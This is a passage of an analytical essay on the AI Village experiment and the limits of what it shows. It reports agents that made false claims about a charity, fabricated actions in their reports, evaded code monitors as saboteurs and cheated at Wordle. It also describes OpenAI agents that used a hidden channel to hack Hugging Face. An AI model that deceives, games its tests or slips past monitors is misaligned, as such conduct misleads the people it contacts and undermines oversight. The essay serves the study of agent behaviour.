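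Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the claim of social proof in its memory. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning, which matters for understanding the models, but a charity that received a false endorsement was misled either way. The puzzle emails also contained invented testimonials and user numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all of them truthful.

A month after Tekofsky published that account on 21 November 2025, the staff gave the agents a new goal, "Do random acts of kindness!" The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation to developers and educators, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), and two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, wrote "I can't remember the last time I was this angry" on the social network Bluesky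 after Claude Opus 4.5 sent him a thank-you email on Christmas Day.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the Village's public records to confirm that the agent had sent the message. The agent had found Pike's email address in the details of a code change on GitHub. Willison thought it obvious that agents would make mistakes, and objected to letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review.

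Binksmith replied that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently, and that they needed email accounts to attempt real-world tasks. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but accepted that the staff should probably have acted during the poverty goal. The point about time is fair for a thank-you note, which takes seconds to delete, but weaker for the October emails, which contained false claims about a real charity. By December the staff had already described the problem in public.

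On 26 December the staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. In April 2026, during the second fundraiser, they added a tool for requesting approval. Before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must now submit the recipient and the message to the staff. They approve a message only if it should provide "substantial value to the human recipient", because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents can still reply freely to people who write to them first, and can contact AIs outside the Village without asking.

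The approval rule still depends on the agents obeying it. As Willison pointed out about the December instruction, an agent with an unrestricted computer could open a free email account somewhere else.

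## What the AI Village can and cannot show about AI agents

The Village's agents spent four days looking for a mailing list that had never existed, which shows that AI agents can make that kind of mistake. People disagree about how much more researchers can learn from the Village.

Some of its donors support it mainly as science. In comments under AI Digest's 2025 funding appeal, Becker explained that ordinary benchmark tasks have to be self-contained and easy for a program to score. AI systems were on course to top nearly all the hard technical benchmarks, yet they couldn't run a basic experiment. Becker thought studying that gap would reveal a lot about what AI can and can't do. Jenner was also interested in the models' psychology. Models from different companies show different personalities when they work on the same goal in the same environment, though Jenner thought it would be hard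 to turn regular viewers' intuitions into something other people could use.

Kokotajlo calls the Village a qualitative benchmark for what agents can do by themselves and what they tend to do. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he adds that it is more realistic than most benchmarks, because agents can recruit people to help them, and that it is more likely to reveal abilities nobody had thought to test for.

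AI Digest itself makes limited claims for the Village. Tekofsky writes that it provides "existence proofs of agent behavior, not controlled measurements", meaning cases that show something can happen but not how often it does. In 2025 a team member commented under *Season recap of the village* that the Village was meant more to make current abilities easier to see than to produce novel research, which was why the team ran one continuous Village instead of many experiments. The team member was replying to a critic who thought existing work, such as agents that play Minecraft and hide-and-seek, already showed these abilities, and argued that real-world goals are closer to office work than games are.

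A single example can refute the claim that agents never do something. But many of AI Digest's more interesting claims need stronger evidence because they are comparisons. These include claims that Claude models exaggerate their achievements, that Gemini models wrongly assume their computers are broken, and that newer models stay on task for longer.

### One copy of each model

The Village normally runs one continuous copy of each model, so after six months an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the memory that copy has built up. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says models arrive with their own personalities, but agents can also develop a persona through what they choose to remember.

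Observing the same copy for longer doesn't solve this problem. An accident in the first week can shape the next thousand hours, so those hours aren't independent observations. To separate the effects of the model from those of its memory, researchers could start twenty copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty memories and count how many come to believe they are trapped. They could also give the original copy's memory to a different model. If that model began to despair too, the memory would be the more likely cause.

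In 2025 the staff fixed Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer and talked to the model until it seemed better. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026), it later wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which claimed "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary in the system. This time the staff asked the other agents to help, and it recovered in nine minutes. The relapse may mean that the model is prone to this kind of belief. But it happened in the same copy of the model, so something left in its memory could also explain it.

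The evidence about OpenAI's o3 is better because the staff also tried it with an empty memory. In an article on falsehoods in the Village, Tekofsky reports that o3 proposed a made-up name and password when it got stuck setting up a Twitter account, and invented a person called Alex Doe when asked for a personal website. Tekofsky thinks o3 fills gaps with plausible placeholders and later forgets that they are fake. Since o3 did this without months of Village history, the habit of inventing placeholders probably comes from the model, though this is based on only a few trials.

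Other researchers work with far larger samples. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 records of agents at work, from 21 benchmarks, and analyses 27,803 of them, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. One odd run has little effect on results from a sample that large. But the study excludes runs with several agents, so it can't show how a false belief spreads through a group. The Village is more useful for studying that, despite its tiny sample. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is another source of this kind, with case studies of long-running agents that have their own email accounts and machines, on an isolated server.

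### Scaffolds, other agents and outside help

Becker was also unsure how well the Village's prompts, tools and scaffold elicit a model's full ability. Tekofsky accepts that the general-purpose scaffold may hide some abilities. An agent that could send email through a direct software connection might struggle to do so by clicking through Gmail. This particularly affected models from early 2025, which were poor at using a screen.

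To check whether the Village's scaffold was holding models back, the staff added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with agents. Binksmith reports that they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies over four months, and concludes that the Village's scaffold is unlikely to hold models back much compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

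That is reassuring, but the comparison was informal. The staff relied on their impressions, which might miss smaller differences, and each copy had its own memory and history. The comparison also covered only one fairly recent Anthropic model, so it provides little evidence about the models of early 2025 or those of other companies. Binksmith mentions that Gemini agents need extra reminders about how to click.

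Specialised scaffolds could do better on particular tasks. Developers have built some for Pokémon that help a model navigate the game without relying on its poor vision. Binksmith prefers a general scaffold partly because a specialised one makes it hard to tell how much of the work the programmer has done. A general scaffold is a reasonable choice for comparing models on many kinds of goals, but it also makes a failure in the Village weak evidence that a company couldn't get the same model to succeed.

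The other agents also make it harder to judge any one model. A capable agent may do badly because a weaker one has misled it, as o3 did with the mailing list. AI Digest has rerun a few of the Village's goals with a single agent, and Tekofsky says the lone agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village, but doesn't give scores or the number of runs. If the finding holds up, the time agents take from one another roughly cancels out the benefit of having more of them.

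Agents can also help each other. In a contest to play as many video games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the staff repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it tried. This comparison is closer to a real experiment than most of what happens in the Village, because the staff changed one feature and observed the effect.

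People who help the agents can also distort the results. In a comment on Kokotajlo's pitch, someone connected with Lighthaven, a conference venue, complained that people in AI safety and related circles were sometimes helping the agents. The commenter wanted to know whether agents could win over strangers. Lighthaven had declined to host the agents' event largely for this reason, though the deal was also poor.

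A team member mostly agreed, and said the staff were trying out a Village without public chat. But they also argued that an agent shows strategic ability if it works out for itself who is likely to be sympathetic. This seems right, provided nobody in the chat has suggested whom to ask. The staff have since closed the chat and started to review messages to strangers. Those changes protect the public and make it clearer that the agents' plans are their own, but they also limit the agents' freedom to recruit people, which Kokotajlo had counted as an advantage of the Village.

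Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the agents more often assumed they were in training or a test. Gemini 3 Pro referred to the last day of the year as "Day 274" of "this simulation". An agent may treat the people it emails differently if it thinks they aren't real, so its behaviour is a less reliable guide to what it would do elsewhere.

### Looking for deception

The false emails that agents sent to charities raised the question of whether agents lie intentionally. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the staff hadn't noticed any case in which an agent stated an intention to lie in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and then lied. The staff then reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. For example, agents gave fake web addresses or reported actions they never took.

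So the staff had missed dozens of cases while following the Village day by day, which is a good argument for systematic searches. The cases make up about one in every 1,700 summaries, but that isn't the rate at which agents lie, since many of the summaries may not have involved communicating with anyone. More importantly, a search for stated intent can't find a falsehood that the agent never described as one. Tekofsky says self-serving claims of that kind were more common, as in the Claude agents' emails about Heifer International. The search can also miss cases because a summary can leave out part of the agent's reasoning. If the staff classified the 64 cases correctly, the true number is at least 64.

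In early 2026 the staff tested deception more directly. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how 12 agents had to build a role-playing video game together. Every agent secretly rolled a die at the start of each day, and anyone who rolled a one became a saboteur for that day. Saboteurs had to slip a human-recognisable reference to eggs into the game without the other agents noticing. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect.

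Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded as saboteurs, each on its second attempt. The other agents had written programs to search new code for words connected with eggs, and Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg shape instead. Tekofsky lists four agents that the others caught: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which announced its plan in the group chat. Sonnet 4.6 had at first refused to be a saboteur, but accepted the role when it got another chance. It called its refusal an ethical decision, but it was also worried that the others would vote it out and stop it from working on the game.

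The agents also punished an innocent one. Technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the others suspicious. By the second day DeepSeek-V3.2 was so convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur that it claimed to see an "EGG" pattern in the blank spaces of a file GPT-5 had written. Everyone voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised. The pattern was imaginary, but a reader who went through the records found that the file really was strange, because badly broken indentation had made 92% of it spaces. Another agent had been calling for an urgent investigation. The same reader found that all but one of the votes against suspected saboteurs were unanimous, which fits the staff's view that the agents agree with one another too readily.

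The game shows that some agents can deceive others and learn from failed attempts. It doesn't show that they would choose to deceive, because the rules required it. It also can't rank the models, since the dice gave them unequal chances to be the saboteur, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 never got the role. A fairer version would give every model the role the same number of times and start them all with the same memory.

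### The Hugging Face attack as a test

If the Village shows how agents tend to behave, people who follow it should be better at predicting what agents do elsewhere. AI Digest's staff think a major security incident in 2026 supports this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

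After OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, AI Digest compared it with events in the Village and found many parallels. In both settings, some agents made themselves leaders, divided up the work and left notes for others. In January 2026, when the Village's agents were supposed to elect a leader, all the GPT agents ran the election's infrastructure instead. GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle, much as OpenAI's agents looked for ways to game their tests. Agents in both settings sometimes accepted bad instructions from one another, and a few refused.

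But the two setups were very different. The Village ran one copy each of 27 models and gave them an open group chat, internet access and an address for contacting the staff. OpenAI was running about 1,200 copies of two models, mostly on separate tasks, and gave them no internet access or way to communicate. The Village's safeguards against hacking were always on, while OpenAI's were sometimes off.

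AI Digest also reports differences in behaviour between the Village's agents and OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents mostly had impossible tasks, and the staff saw this as one cause of their misconduct. The staff say the Village's agents haven't turned to desperate measures when given impossible tasks, such as reducing global poverty and global suffering. They suggest this is because nobody rewards or selects the Village's agents for success, and the agents probably know it. The staff also hadn't seen the Village's agents abandon their goals for the good of the group, as OpenAI's did. Because the Village's agents cooperate openly, the staff can't use the Village to study how agents start cooperating in secret.

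The parallels mostly concern the least alarming parts of the incident. A regular viewer could have expected agents to organise themselves and bend the rules of a test. Expecting them to set up a hidden channel and attack another company for days is a much bigger step, and nothing AI Digest describes in the Village comes close to that.

The staff acknowledge that they picked observations to fit an incident they already knew about. With more than a year of records to search, they could probably have found a parallel for almost anything OpenAI's agents did. They also say they seem to have been much less surprised than most people. There is some evidence that other people were surprised, since Cotra, who investigated the attack and knows the field well, wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But AI Digest doesn't point to any prediction its staff recorded beforehand. Next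 time, they could use Sage's forecasting tools to publish probabilities for particular kinds of agent behaviour outside the Village, then compare their accuracy with that of forecasters who don't follow it.

### Could the Village help companies build stronger AI?

Some critics of Kokotajlo's pitch worried that the Village might help the wrong people. Once researchers can measure an ability, AI companies can try to improve their scores on it. One commenter gave the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures whose image-recognition contest helped set off the modern AI boom. Another expected the Village to develop the infrastructure for large-scale "open-world" evaluations, in which agents pursue goals in the real world instead of completing a fixed set of tasks. If the Village became popular, people who cared less about safety might copy it.

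Kokotajlo considered this the main way the Village could do more harm than good. But the argument would apply equally to METR and other organisations that test AI models, and Kokotajlo thinks their work is probably beneficial. Kokotajlo also asked whether, if information about AI's abilities is harmful, people who worry about AI should be trying to suppress it or asking the companies to keep quiet.

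A critic answered that sharing what is already known is different from building a new way to measure progress. The danger comes from tests that companies can easily repeat, because they can change a model, run the test again and keep whatever raised the score. The comparison with METR doesn't resolve this concern, since METR's tests might have the same problem.

The Village is currently a poor tool for that purpose, though. It has no overall score, each goal takes days, and nobody can rerun its history from the same starting point. A leading company can also already run far more agents than AI Digest can, as OpenAI did with 1,200. The objection would be stronger if the staff made the Village more scientific, because repeated runs, fresh copies and clear scores would make it more useful to the companies too.

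### Opening the data to researchers

The staff can't study most of what the agents produce, and in June 2026 they offered the Village's records to outside researchers. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 1.14 million steps of computer use, with screenshots, as well as 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. The staff review each access request. Researchers must agree not to train AI systems on the data without written permission, which slightly eases the worry about helping companies.

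Researchers can use the records to check the staff's stories and to count things the staff have only described. Binksmith suggests asking which agents overstate their success most often, or how their willingness to cooperate changes over time. But the staff have repeatedly changed the prompts, tools and memory system, so a change in behaviour may come from the scaffold. They publish a dated list of these changes, but not the scaffold's code or the full logs of exact prompts. They also warn researchers to check an agent's account of its work against the screenshots.

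Even simple counts can mislead. The documentation includes a short program showing that Claude agents have used the word "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all other agents combined. That may reflect Claude's style, but the total also depends on how many Claude agents there are and how much they write.

AI Digest offers small grants for work on the data and has announced the winners of a "Swarmchasing Hackathon". The announcement's subtitle, "The first known Chinese fleet of agents", suggests that at least some entrants were looking for groups of agents outside the Village.

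Outsiders were already studying the Village before the data release. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026) is a guest post by Kozobarich and another unaffiliated observer, who spent many hours documenting how the two models behave and affect other agents. A later guest post treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case of misalignment that builds up over time. Both are detailed case studies, but like the Village itself, they cover only one copy of each model. No academic papers seem to have used the dataset yet.

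Some of the missing experiments may come from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS's *AI Village*, which describes its research stream, invites participants to analyse the existing data or run their own version of the Village to test specific hypotheses. They could give several fresh copies of a model the same goal and see which of the events in the Village happen again.
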